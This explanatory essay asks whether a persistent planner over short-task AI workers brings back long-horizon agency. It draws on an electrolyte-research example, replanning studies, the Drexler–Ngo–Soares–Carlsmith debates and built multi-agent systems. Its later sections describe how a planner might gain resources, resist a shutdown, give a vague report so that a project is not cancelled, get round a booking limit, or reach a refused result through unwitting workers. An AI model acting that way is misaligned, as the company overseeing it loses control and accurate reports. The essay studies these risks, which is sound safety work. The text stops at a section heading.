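# Whether a persistent re-planner over short-horizon AI workers brings back long-horizon agency

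## What is a persistent re-planner, and why might short tasks need one?

A persistent re-planner is whatever keeps the goal of a long project throughout, judges how the project is going, and revises the intermediate aims in light of findings. It can be a person, an AI model or an arrangement of several parts. The term is used in AI safety debates about how to get long pieces of work out of AI systems without building a system that pursues long-term goals. One proposal is to divide the work into short, bounded tasks and give each to a separate model call, which returns a result and has no goal beyond its own task.

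A worker is an AI system whose horizon ends with its own task. Its horizon is how far ahead its choices, or the rewards that trained it, take consequences into account. A worker with a two-hour horizon has little reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, because neither would help it before the task is over. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe further practical advantages. Engineers can more easily confine and audit a worker that sees only a small part of the world, small models can do most of the work, and several workers running independently on the same step have less chance to collude. The proposal to use such workers tries to avoid long-horizon agency, which means choosing actions for their effects over a long period and finding new routes to the goal when something blocks the old one.

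This does not explain where the tasks come from. For some work, a person can write the whole list on the first day. That is harder for research, because findings keep changing what is worth doing next.

Suppose a company wants a better electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between a battery's electrodes. The project goal is an electrolyte that lets a lithium-metal cell keep 80% of its capacity after 1,000 charges. The company allows 40 weeks and divides the work into two-hour worker tasks, about 50 a week. One worker reads a batch of papers, another simulates a mixture, and another analyses last night's lab measurements. The first plan has 2,000 tasks, grouped under a few subgoals, which are intermediate aims that the project may drop if findings change. Most of the tasks concern one promising family of solvents. At the end of week 6, with 300 tasks done, a worker analysing test cells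 finds that every solvent in the family breaks down into the same corrosive compound once the cell gets warm. Of the 1,700 remaining tasks, the 1,400 that tune mixtures of that family are now close to pointless.

A worker could still carry out any of the 1,400 tasks correctly, and no single worker would have reason to object. The worker that made the discovery has finished, so its result can affect the other 34 weeks only if the result is in the plan record and something reads that record and acts on it. The plan record is the stored text or data (goal, findings, open tasks) that carries the project from one short task to the next.

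### The planner's jobs

"Planning" covers several jobs here, and they differ a good deal in how much judgement they take.

| Job | In the electrolyte search | Could a fixed script do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the project goal | Keep the 1,000-charge target while the solvent plan collapses | Yes, as stored text |
| Keep the plan record | File the corrosion result where later tasks will meet it | Partly: a script can store everything, but cannot tell what will matter |
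| Judge progress | Recognise that most of the 300 finished tasks now count for little | Only by measures that someone chose beforehand |
| Drop and choose subgoals | Give up the solvent family and pick another line | Only among alternatives that someone listed beforehand |
| Assign workers | Send out next week's 50 tasks | Yes, once the tasks exist |
| Revise the project goal (sometimes) | Ask whether 1,000 charges is still the right target | No |

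A script that counted finished tasks would show the project as 15% complete and on schedule in week 6. A more sophisticated script might stop work on a solvent family after twenty bad cells in a row. But the corrosion finding is about chemistry and affects 1,400 tasks, and the company could not have written a rule for it in advance without foreseeing it. The same is true of whatever the project finds in week 19.

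The last job, changing the project goal, needs a different kind of justification from the others. The planner can justify dropping a solvent family by pointing to the project goal. But nothing in the plan record can justify changing the goal itself, so the planner has to consider what the company wanted the battery for. Suppose that in week 25 the company's main customer starts to care more about fast charging than long life. Somebody should then reconsider the 1,000-charge target, and whoever is allowed to do so has much more power over the project than someone who only picks the next solvent.

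The jobs can also be split up. A person could hold the goal while a script assigns workers and a model proposes subgoals. Companies already run multi-agent systems that divide these jobs in different ways.

### A long task that needs no re-planner

A task does not need a planner just because it is long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Language models that write out the whole solution at once can handle five or six disks but almost always fail with more, because a small chance of error at each move compounds. Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at the Cognizant AI Lab, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to solve the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

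Each call made a single move. Its prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The worker returned the next move and the resulting position, and the program put these into the next prompt. For every move, the program collected several independent answers and accepted one once it was three votes ahead of any rival. It threw away answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because such answers were more often wrong and tended to be wrong at the same steps.

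The arithmetic of the voting explains why this works. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and, as a worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. Then the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and no voting, the chance of completing a million moves is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per move, so the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method could in principle handle much longer tasks. In the real run, most moves needed only the first few votes, though one took 18 rounds.

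A fixed program could do all the planner's work in this experiment because the record was tiny and always sufficient. Once the disks are in a given position, how they got there hardly matters. No subgoal ever needed dropping either, since the prompt contained a correct strategy from the start. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they study execution rather than insight, their term for producing ideas and plans. They did make a first attempt at automating insight, in which some workers repeatedly split a problem in two and others voted on the proposed splits. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication is another task for which people have long known a good decomposition.

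Voting probably wouldn't help much in week 6, because it needs right answers that match. Good chemists who read the corrosion finding might each propose a different, defensible new plan. If copies of one model all proposed the same plan, they might agree only because they share the same training. Meyerson and colleagues write that an extension to insight would have to handle inexact matches between ideas and uncertainty that no amount of sampling removes, among other problems.

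### Stepping back, and how often to do it

What the Hanoi run never needed was stepping back: abandoning a subgoal that no longer looks promising and returning to the higher goal to choose another. People do this at every scale, when they give up a line of research and when they give up a search term. AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built, did something similar in its search over moves, following a line of play while it looked good and then putting its effort elsewhere. (Whether a model that learns the skill broadly would also turn it on its own values is a separate question.)

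A search tree shows what happens when a planner steps back too rarely or too often. A project with ten choices in a row and five options at each has about 9.8 million complete routes. A planner that never steps back from a line until it has exhausted it is doing depth-first search. If its first choice was wrong, it will work through nearly two million routes before it tries another. A planner that steps back after every move approaches breadth-first search, which looks at all the options on one level before going deeper. It will open some 2.4 million partial routes before it completes one. Both searches need far more steps than a project with 2,000 tasks allows. In the electrolyte search, the first planner would keep tuning mixtures that can't work until week 34. The second would switch solvents every few days and never stay with one long enough to charge a cell 1,000 times.

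*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) gives an exact standard for when an agent should step back. An optimal agent deliberates whenever doing so would change its intentions, meaning the aims it has committed to, and never otherwise. No agent can follow this standard directly, because it usually has to deliberate to find out whether deliberating would change anything. Practical designs therefore need warning signs that take little computation to check.

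Parsons and colleagues tried two such signs on a simulated robot that had to fetch potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. A navigation system drove the robot and sent a higher-level deliberator two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far the robot had achieved its current aim and one for how adequate the current route was. The deliberator reconsidered when the first number rose or the second fell. About 20 seconds into the run, the robot found the main door to room A closed. The navigator found a way round through a cluttered corridor, but the route's adequacy dropped to 0.2, and the deliberator decided to go to room B first. When the robot came back, the door was still closed and the adequacy fell again. This time there was no alternative, so the deliberator kept the aim and the robot took the corridor. By the exact standard the second deliberation was wasted, but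 the deliberator had almost no way to detect this beforehand.

The same design has a weakness that also applies to the electrolyte project. The deliberator received only those two numbers, so it could not have detected a door that opened on an unexpected shortcut, as Parsons and colleagues point out. Similarly, information about the corrosion reaches a planner over short-task workers only if the worker's report allows for findings that nobody requested.

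The classic experiments on how often an agent should reconsider are in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated world that changes while an agent acts in it, to compare "bold" agents, which carry a plan through without reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider before every step. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) gives the usual summary, that bold agents do better when the world is fairly static and cautious agents do better when it changes fast. In a static world, an aim that made sense yesterday probably still makes sense, so checking it wastes time. The 2011 paper's own tests only partly fit this pattern. More cautious agents did better in a fast-changing flight simulation, but the differences in a changing world of toy blocks were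 unclear.

Research fits neither description well. The project's knowledge of solvent chemistry changes in jumps, even though the chemistry itself stays the same. A bold policy would have worked well for the electrolyte project for six weeks and then wasted most of the remaining time.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found a similar trade-off in agents built on language models. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, play a survival game called Crafter and search for a target in a network while seeing only the nearby part. They varied how often the model wrote a new plan, from every step to never. In both settings, it did best when it replanned at some steps but not all. In the network search, the agent that replanned at every step also doubled back the most.

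Their account of the trade-off is a comparison of two quantities. The benefit of replanning is the expected difference V(new plan) − V(old plan), where V is the future reward the agent can expect if it follows that plan. The cost is the computation, plus any delay, plus a cost of instability, which they model as

k · f · (1 − Q),

with f for how often the agent replans, Q for the average quality of its plans and k for a constant. An old plan loses value as the situation moves away from it, so the case for a new one strengthens over time and after surprises. Telling the model to plan only when necessary did not work reliably; it tended to plan always or never. Training did better. A smaller model that first imitated examples of planning and then practised by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) dropped outdated plans in favour of new ones more often than it had after imitation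 alone, 41% against 35% by the rating of another model.

In *PilotRL* (2025), by contrast, a trained agent did best on BabyAI, a set of tasks in a simple grid world, when it updated its plan at every step. When it updated only every fifth step, its success rate dropped by 14.96% and its path lengthened to 24.5 steps, compared with 18.2 when it updated every second step and fewer still when it updated every step. The two findings are probably compatible. The agent in *PilotRL* had learned to work with a fresh plan at each step, so less frequent updates took away something it relied on. And in the formula of Paglieri and colleagues, the harm from instability shrinks to zero as plans get better, so a good planner can replan often. If that is right, no single rate will suit a whole project, and the planner will also have to decide when to reconsider its plan. These experiments used small or older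 models in games, and a stronger planner might have a different best rate.

### Does real work divide this way?

More fundamentally, inventive work may not be divisible into two-hour pieces at all. An engineer designing a measuring instrument may find that a different algorithm fixes a problem with the laser, or that a chip's limitation stops mattering once someone asks what the users really need. To see this, the engineer has to understand the laser, the algorithm and the users together. If most invention is like that, workers with narrow tasks will miss the best solutions, and the planner will have to know the whole project in detail. It would then need to be much more capable than a planner that only keeps a list of tasks.

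Specialists who send each other messages seem to be enough for an organisation designing a car, where people know in advance what kinds of part there are and roughly what each feature is worth. Suppose the parts do not fit inside the body. The layout team sends a request to the body designers, who enlarge the shell. A simulated crash then exposes a weak bracket, and a request with tighter specifications goes to whoever designs brackets. The messages contain the context they need, so nobody has to keep the whole car in their head. This approach is less convincing for the electrolyte search, where the week-6 finding raises a question that belongs to no existing specialist.

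Even when work can be divided, every handover involves a choice about what to pass on. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how this choice affects programming work. They started an AI coding agent on 75 repair tasks from a standard benchmark, interrupted it at set points, such as its first edit or first test result, and had a second agent take over. At each of the resulting 181 handover points, they tested the second agent with the same half-finished code and either nothing else, the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or notes under set headings. They repeated this with three different models as the second agent, for a total of 2,172 runs.

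Any record of the earlier work saved the successor a lot of effort. The full log cut the median number of actions and observations by 57–59%, and the two kinds of notes cut it by 20–46%. The records had less effect on whether the successor solved the problem. The full log raised the success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points, while notes clearly raised it for only one of the three models. So the notes had left out something useful, but they were also much shorter. The successor's first prompt had a median of 87,000 characters with the full log, about 10,000 with notes and 7,200 with neither.

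Successors without a record spent the most effort when the first agent had seen a test fail and begun to respond. The files showed the latest edit, but not which test had failed or why the code had changed. A re-planner needs this kind of information, because if its plan record lists only what worked, it will send later workers down routes that earlier ones have ruled out. However, KC and Budathoki tested a case that was easier than the electrolyte search in two respects. Each run had only one handover, and the goal stayed the same, so no successor had to notice that the job was no longer worth doing.

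A long project makes the choice harder, because nobody knows at the time which details will matter. Suppose that in week 2 a worker measuring the conductivity of a mixture noticed that one warm cell had turned slightly brown. This had no bearing on conductivity, so a good short summary would have left it out. Four weeks later, it would have been recognizable as the first sign of the corrosion. The project could keep everything instead, but at the length of those coding logs, roughly 80,000 characters a task, 2,000 tasks would produce 160 million characters, and something would still have to pick out what matters. Alternatively, each worker could be told enough about the project goal to judge what might matter later. That would not by itself give the worker a stake in the goal, but its task would no longer be self-contained.

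## Why might the planner bring back what short horizons were meant to remove?

A worker with a short horizon has little reason to gather resources, resist shutdown or tell a lie that only benefits it next month. The planner in the electrolyte search plans over 40 weeks, and all three can be useful over that much time.

The benefit of acquiring resources is the easiest to quantify. Suppose that in week 3 the planner could spend all 50 of its tasks on securing time at a second laboratory, which would raise the project's output from 50 tasks a week to 60. This loses 50 tasks that week, but it gains 370 over the remaining 37 weeks, so the project comes out 320 tasks ahead. The gain is the same whether the planner asks the company for the laboratory time or finds some way to take it. Avoiding correction can also serve the project goal. If the company stops the project in week 20, no cell will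 reach 1,000 charges, so anything that makes a stop less likely helps. Deception can help for the same reason. A frank report of the corrosion in week 6 might lead the company to cancel the project, while a vague one would give the planner time to find another solvent.

These reasons exist for any project of this length. It is harder to say whether some part of the system would act on them, partly because people mean different things when they say agency has come back.

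### Three senses in which agency could return

They may mean that the whole system, made up of the plan record, the workers and whatever does the planning, steers the project to its goal and finds another route when one is blocked. An observer can test this from outside by putting obstacles in the way.

They may mean that some part of the system was rewarded for foresight during training. Its reward for a step would then have depended on what happened later, such as whether a battery cell still held its charge in week 38.

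Or they may mean that some part of the system has its own goals for months or years ahead, chooses its behaviour to reach them, and would keep them if its instructions changed.

A system can steer without rewarded foresight or distant goals in any of its parts. Suppose that every Monday a program starts a fresh call to a language model, gives it the plan record and asks which 50 tasks would now do most for the 1,000-charge goal. The model's developers trained it to predict text and then to answer questions, rewarding each answer on its own merits. The call ends when the list is complete, and next Monday's call has no memory apart from the record. In week 7, a capable enough model would read about the corrosion and propose another family of solvents. The system would keep returning to its goal for 40 weeks, even if no call cared about anything beyond its own answer. (Myopic training does not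 guarantee that the calls would be so indifferent, but it makes the case possible.)

Companies work a little like this. A firm can follow a ten-year strategy while most of its staff mainly want to satisfy their managers this quarter. The comparison is imperfect because someone at the top may well care about the long-term result.

Rewarding a planner for distant results also doesn't guarantee that it will have distant goals of its own, because it might learn to pursue those results only when somebody asks. And a model might pick up distant goals by accident, from training that never rewarded distant results.

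### The case for "yes"

The worry about planners began as an objection to Comprehensive AI Services, a picture of advanced AI that Eric Drexler describes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In this picture, people get general and even superhuman capability from a large collection of AI services. Each service has a bounded task, and some develop new services. Nobody needs to build a single agent with open-ended goals.

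In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo accepts that developers could train many services to be bounded and short-sighted, but he doubts that this is true of the overseer, which allocates the other services. Combining services to do well on new tasks seems to require a broad understanding of the world. The overseer would also have to carry out and monitor complex plans, so its training would probably need arbitrarily long episodes, the stretches of activity over which training counts reward. If such an overseer had goals, it could use the services to achieve them. Some combination of services could probably serve most goals it might have, because the approach only works if some combination can do most complex tasks.

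Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a related dilemma to Drexler. He expects that engineers who split a system into services will either lose what makes intelligence useful or end up with one piece so generally intelligent that it poses the whole alignment problem (getting an AI system to do what people intend) by itself. In a project made of short tasks, the planner is the obvious candidate for that piece.

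Applied to such a project, the case has six premises:

1. A long research project needs something that keeps the project goal and revises the subgoals as findings come in.
2. To do this well, it must be a single system with broad knowledge of the world, which chooses steps for their effects months later.
3. It will then steer towards the project goal and find a new route whenever something blocks the old one.
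4. A system that reliably steers towards a distant outcome has distant goals of its own.
5. Nearly any distant goal gives a system reasons to gain resources, avoid correction and sometimes deceive.
6. The planner can act on those reasons, because it decides what the workers do.

If all these premises are right, a project can be harmful even when each of its workers is harmless. For research, the corrosion finding makes it hard to deny that a re-planner is needed, and a planner that couldn't find new routes would be of little use. The other premises are more open to dispute.

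### Must the planner be one powerful system?

Drexler calls the case for treating any system of capable AI agents as one agent "extraordinarily weak". He starts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. These conditions require so little that a rational AI system can meet them without having a grand aim. A system that never acts meets them, as does one that acts only once or values all outcomes equally. A superhumanly intelligent translator could also meet them while only turning one text into another.

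Groups are even less likely to behave as one maximiser. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can reach a result worse for all of them than some alternative. Services can compete for the same job, or one can propose a plan while another criticises it. A fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input, cannot negotiate or adapt to suit another system's purposes. Anyone dealing with several agents can choose which one to talk to, including a rival of the one that answered last.

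Drexler's example of a translator is also relevant to Ngo's point about broad knowledge. Knowing more about the world makes the translator better at translating, but its task is still only to translate. Similarly, a planner could know a great deal about chemistry, laboratories and the company while its only task is to write next week's list.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would go further and build the overseer itself from bounded services. In the electrolyte search, one call might list new lines of research after the corrosion report. A second would forecast how each line would turn out, a third would look for mistakes in the forecasts, and a fourth would predict which options the company would approve. A simple program would then pick the option with the best ratings. Each call could finish within an hour or two.

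Ngo thought the real disagreement would then be about competitiveness, since a planner split into pieces might do much worse than a unified one. He gave his own essay as an example of work that is hard to split, because he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. The decision in week 6 seems similar. Forecasting how a new solvent will perform requires knowing why the old ones failed, what the laboratory can make, and that a cell turned brown in week 2. Each of the four calls would need most of this understanding. They could still have it, but then each would be a powerful and well-informed system, and any gain in safety would have to come from the narrowness of its task.

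The argument also risks becoming empty if "service" is defined too broadly. Ngo points out that if any useful computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and a combination of services can be dangerous in all the usual ways. Drexler's point about communication gives a partial answer. The company can question the forecasting call directly, whereas nobody can question one lobe of a brain about another.

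I think Drexler's argument refutes the general claim that capable parts must add up to one agent, but it is less reassuring about this design. He notes that computational systems need not act in an open world, accumulate changes over time, or pursue outcomes beyond their immediate task. The electrolyte project as a whole does all three. It acts through a real laboratory, its plan record grows for 40 weeks, and it pursues an outcome beyond any single task. The company has also given every part the same project goal, so the parts won't compete or criticise each other unless engineers arrange it. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally. He expects researchers to see many unintended interactions between services and to learn from them.

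### From finding new routes to having distant goals

The move from steering to having distant goals is the least secure part of the case. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) seems to support it. Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is going on inside it. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares thinks it is almost a tautology that long projects in a surprising world require this kind of behaviour, because a system that wandered off after every setback would not reach its original goal.

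Soares explained in an earlier comment why a plan made in advance cannot do the same job. Suppose each week of the 40-week electrolyte search could bring only four kinds of finding. A plan for every case would need 4^40 branches, or about 10^24. Its author would also have to work out what each imaginary finding implied about chemistry, though nearly all of them would never happen. It takes far less work to have something read the real findings as they arrive.

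Soares's argument is a good one for having a re-planner, and it shows that a successful system will steer, but it doesn't show that any part of the system has distant goals of its own. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this objection in reply. If a system wants X only in the sense that it proposes good strategies that adapt to obstacles when somebody asks for X, then people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk usually depend on people being unable to do this. Christiano thought that Soares's argument was persuasive mainly because it switched between this meaning of "want" and the one in which a system has goals of its own.

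Changing the target of the electrolyte search could test where the planner's persistence comes from. Suppose that in week 25 the company replaces the target of 1,000 charges with one for fast charging. If the planner's persistence came from the goal written in its prompt, it will now work just as persistently on fast charging. If it had its own goal of long battery life, it has a reason to look for ways to keep serving that goal. But if it understood the test, it might also have a reason to comply and wait. A smooth change of target is therefore good evidence only about planners that couldn't gain by pretending to accept the new one.

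Chess programs show that a system can steer toward a goal within a very narrow domain. They find ways to win whatever the opponent plays, but as another reply to Soares observed, they do nothing to stop somebody from flipping over the board, because they can only deal with obstacles that are moves in the game. The example is less reassuring about a research planner, which needs to know about laboratories, budgets and the people who approve them, and so could foresee a decision to stop the project and plan around it. Soares fears that a system with a general skill at getting past obstacles will treat its own shutdown as another obstacle.

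A planner can be flexible about every subgoal because it is firm about the project goal, so its willingness to drop a solvent family is little evidence of how it would respond to a change of target. One participant in the discussion compared many human goals to a business that makes apple pies, which forms when pies are profitable and dissolves without a struggle when they aren't. Someone replied that the owners probably still want money after the business dissolves.

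Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system that comes to want things may not want what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. Similarly, the planner's distant goal might have little to do with batteries. This is alarming only if the planner has goals that a new prompt cannot change, and the argument about obstacles did not settle whether it does.

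One defender of Soares answered that wanting comes in degrees, and that a system that wanted whatever its prompt specified would be safe but would still want things. On this view, whether people will be able to see and control what advanced systems want is a separate question. That seems right, but it means that we can't infer danger from success at long tasks, and that such success can't settle the dispute. Another participant predicted, with 70% confidence, that by December 2025 AI systems would write novels that readers in blind comparisons preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He expected such systems to do this without general goals that carried over between situations. Others replied that he had not said how to measure whether the system was still "tool-like", which was what they disagreed about.

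Measurements of persistence also do not show whether an agent has a goal that would outlast its task. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports that agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. For three other simple tests, the correlation was above 0.8. These preliminary results fit the idea that adapting to obstacles and doing longer work go together.

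### Do the habits of good research bring danger with them?

Soares made a more detailed case in a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, which Karnofsky (2023) summarises in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Their dispute is about convergent instrumental subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal, such as keeping options open, gaining widely useful resources and avoiding shutdown. Both agreed that a powerful system is dangerous if it aims at these and does not reliably avoid obviously unintended or dangerous actions, such as releasing a bioweapon.

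They considered a training method that Karnofsky chose because it seemed fairly safe. Developers take a language model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3 and train it a little further, perhaps for ten episodes, to imitate a particular alignment researcher, called Alice. Alice would never do anything terrible, so a perfect copy would be safe too.

Soares thought the danger would enter when a plan doesn't specify the next step. Alice has examined the parts of a neural network, as her plan required, and now has a pile of observations but no instructions for using them. The planner in week 6 is in a similar position. Soares argued that to predict what Alice does next, a model needs general habits such as forming a picture of the whole problem, gaining knowledge and options, and removing obstacles. Without them it will drift, perhaps by examining the same parts again. In the electrolyte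 search, drifting would mean continuing to tune the corroding solvents.

Soares expects these habits to carry over to new situations better than restraint does, because human writing is full of people overcoming obstacles and has fewer examples that show exactly where a decent person would stop. A system that is slightly wrong about how to gain options will also get feedback when it fails to gain them, but nothing comparable corrects a mistake about what it should refuse to do.

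Soares was about 85% confident in this. Karnofsky considered it much less likely, though he could imagine reaching about 70% after more detailed thought. He thought that creative work doesn't need so many of these habits, and that a system could do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many other ways. A later reviewer of the exchange sided with Soares on this point, arguing that even purely mental work requires people to make and carry out plans for how to think.

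Soares explained that the 85% came from playing through imaginary training runs and looking for ways they might go wrong, not from measurement. Karnofsky trusted this exercise less than Soares did. They tried to name observations that would change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should change his if AI systems became the main contributors to solid alignment papers while still seeming silly in important ways and showing little sign of reflecting on their goals. Karnofsky would change his own if AI systems often led good research in other sciences but produced nothing comparable in alignment. Soares doubted they would agree on which alignment papers counted.

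Part of the argument would hold even if the planner never acquired distant goals of its own. In Karnofsky's usage, a system aims at something if it acts as though it were trying to get it, perhaps as a side effect of another aim. A good planner that reserves laboratory time and keeps a second solvent family as a backup is already gaining resources and options, as the company wants. These habits become a problem if they extend to things the company would forbid and the planner's restraint does not extend as far.

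### Which motives does safety depend on?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers four things that affect whether an AI system will go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. They are how much it wants the power it could gain, how averse it is to the means of getting it, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how satisfied it is with the best legitimate option. Long-term goals mainly increase the first, because power takes time to acquire and use. A planner might therefore have some reason to seize resources but not do so, because its other motives outweigh that reason.

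Carlsmith also answers the claim that a system which steers must have distant goals of its own. He argues that customers mostly want a system that follows instructions safely, including instructions to pursue long-term outcomes. He compares such a system to a virtuous person who works hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it. Such a person can pursue the outcome tenaciously, but their commitment is to acting well. A planner of this kind would work towards 1,000 charges because the company had asked for it. If the company told it to stop in week 20, following instructions would require it to stop.

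It also wouldn't resist the stop so that it could follow more instructions later. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that refuses to lie now even if refusing leads it to tell five lies later, because its rule against lying applies to its current action and not to the total number of lies it tells. He thinks instruction-following should work the same way. This seems to me the best answer to the fourth premise, because it describes a planner that persistently pursues a distant outcome but has no reason to pursue it once the instruction is gone. Whether developers can reliably produce such a planner is a separate question.

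Carlsmith observes that AI systems that deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere or resisted shutdown mostly did so for recognisable purposes, such as being helpful or completing their task. As of November 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of a system going rogue for a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change quickly. This evidence weakens the claim that capable systems already have distant goals of their own, but it also shows that a system may not need such a goal to misbehave. If wanting to finish a task can be enough, a task that lasts 40 weeks gives that motive much more time to lead to misbehaviour.

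Carlsmith concedes that some systems will have to pursue long-term outcomes and will therefore have some reason to seek power. Their restraint will then conflict with their effectiveness, since a system that must obey the law will sometimes make less money than one that can break it undetected. A restrained system may also find the "nearest unblocked neighbour", a harmful route just outside the rule. If the company forbids the planner to book more than ten hours of outside laboratory time without permission, the planner might make six nine-hour bookings. For this reason Carlsmith also wants people to limit the harmful options available to AI systems. He is fairly hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, but thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on the restraint of smarter-than-human systems with strange motives.

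Giving the planner's objective an end date also helps. The second laboratory repays its cost in five weeks, so it is worthwhile for any planner with more than five weeks left. A scheme that took three years to produce a net benefit would be worthless to a planner whose objective counted nothing after week 40. Drexler notes that distant effects add no value when a system's objective has a time limit. This protection disappears if the company keeps one planner running across many projects with an open-ended goal. Ngo's example is "maximise shareholder value", and he reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

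### What could the planner do through its workers?

The planner can pursue something the company has refused by using workers that see only their own tasks. Suppose the company has denied it laboratory time. One worker lists outside laboratories with spare capacity, another drafts a standard contract, a third fills in a payment form, and a fourth summarises the month's spending under broad headings. Each task is ordinary, and a worker that does not know about the refusal has no reason to object. The plan does not depend on the workers conspiring with the planner, so it could work even with Drexler's fixed functions, which could not conspire. The company can limit what the workers are allowed to sign or spend, and it can have somebody check the whole list of tasks, but that person will need to understand the project nearly as well as the planner does.

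The same thing could happen even if no part of the system had a bad motive. Suppose the Monday program requests several task lists and picks the one with the best forecast of reaching 1,000 charges. If the lists that include the forbidden laboratory time get better forecasts, the program will pick one of them. One reply to Soares made the general point that a language model alone might have no worrying goals while the whole system behaves as if it had them. Engineers who want better results also have a reason to let the system handle more and more obstacles without help.

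Such a system should be easier to correct than a planner with distant goals of its own. People can read the forecasts, no part of the system has a motive to falsify them, and a new rule in the selection program might fix the problem. But nothing in the program favors honesty. A poorly informed company is less likely to cancel the project, so the lists that leave it poorly informed may have better forecasts. If they do, the program will pick them.

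## Where do systems already built keep the long-range plan?

The program that asks a fresh model for a new task list every Monday is imaginary, but companies have built similar systems, and some of the builders have described them in detail. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead model that answers a user's question by sending other models to search. Wilson Lin, who works at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has run hundreds of coding agents at once (an agent is a model that uses tools in a loop). His *Towards self-driving codebases* explains how they wrote a web browser early in 2026, and his *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a second project that July, a copy of the database engine SQLite. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind workbench for mathematicians who want agents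 to help with open problems. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, reports what 16 copies of the company's model Claude produced without a lead model.

| Project | What persists between tasks | Who changes subgoals | Who set the goal | How long it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Anthropic | The lead model's plan, saved in an external memory | The lead model | The user, by asking a question | Minutes | 90.2% better than a single model on Anthropic's own test |
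| Browser, Lin | The code, and workers' reports to the planners | A root planner and its subplanners | Cursor's engineers, who rewrote it between runs | One week | Code that mostly ran, at up to 1,000 changes an hour |
| SQLite copy, Lin | The code, design documents and a guide that the agents wrote | Several planners | Cursor's engineers | Four hours to the main comparison, then on to completion | 73–85% of a hidden test suite after four hours, later 100% |
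| Mathematics, Zheng and colleagues | Shared files, including failed attempts | Coordinating agents and the user | The user, who approves the wording | Up to 48 hours in a test without a user | 48% of a set of very hard problems, against 19% for the underlying model |
| C compiler, Carlini | The code, tests, progress files and claims on tasks | Each session for itself, and Carlini through the tests | Carlini | Two weeks | A compiler that can build Linux and passes 99% of most test suites |

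These runs are unusually long. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of the agents in regular use completed at most ten steps before a person intervened. Most of the figures also come from the systems' builders, who chose which runs to write about.

### A lead model with a saved plan

In Anthropic's system, one lead model does nearly all the planner's jobs. It first works out an approach and saves it, because the system cuts off any context (the text a model can see at once) past 200,000 tokens, and a plan that existed only in the conversation could be lost partway through. The lead model then writes a task for each subagent, with an objective, an answer format, advice on sources and boundaries for the work. The subagents search in parallel and report back, and the lead model decides whether to stop, send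 out more subagents or change its strategy.

Writing the tasks turned out to be hard. When Anthropic let the lead model give short instructions, for example to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions or kept searching for nonexistent sources. The engineers responded partly by adding rules to the prompt about how many subagents to use for each kind of question, which left less to the planner's judgement.

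The 90.2% gain is large, but planning may not explain most of it. The multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used four times as many. On another test of web searching, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic doesn't report a result for a single model using as many tokens as the multi-agent system. The task was also unusually easy to divide, since finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 breaks down into dozens of independent searches. Anthropic warned that the design suited coding less well, because fewer coding tasks can run in parallel. The models, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, are now old, and later projects have gone further with code.

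### What happened when Cursor removed the planner

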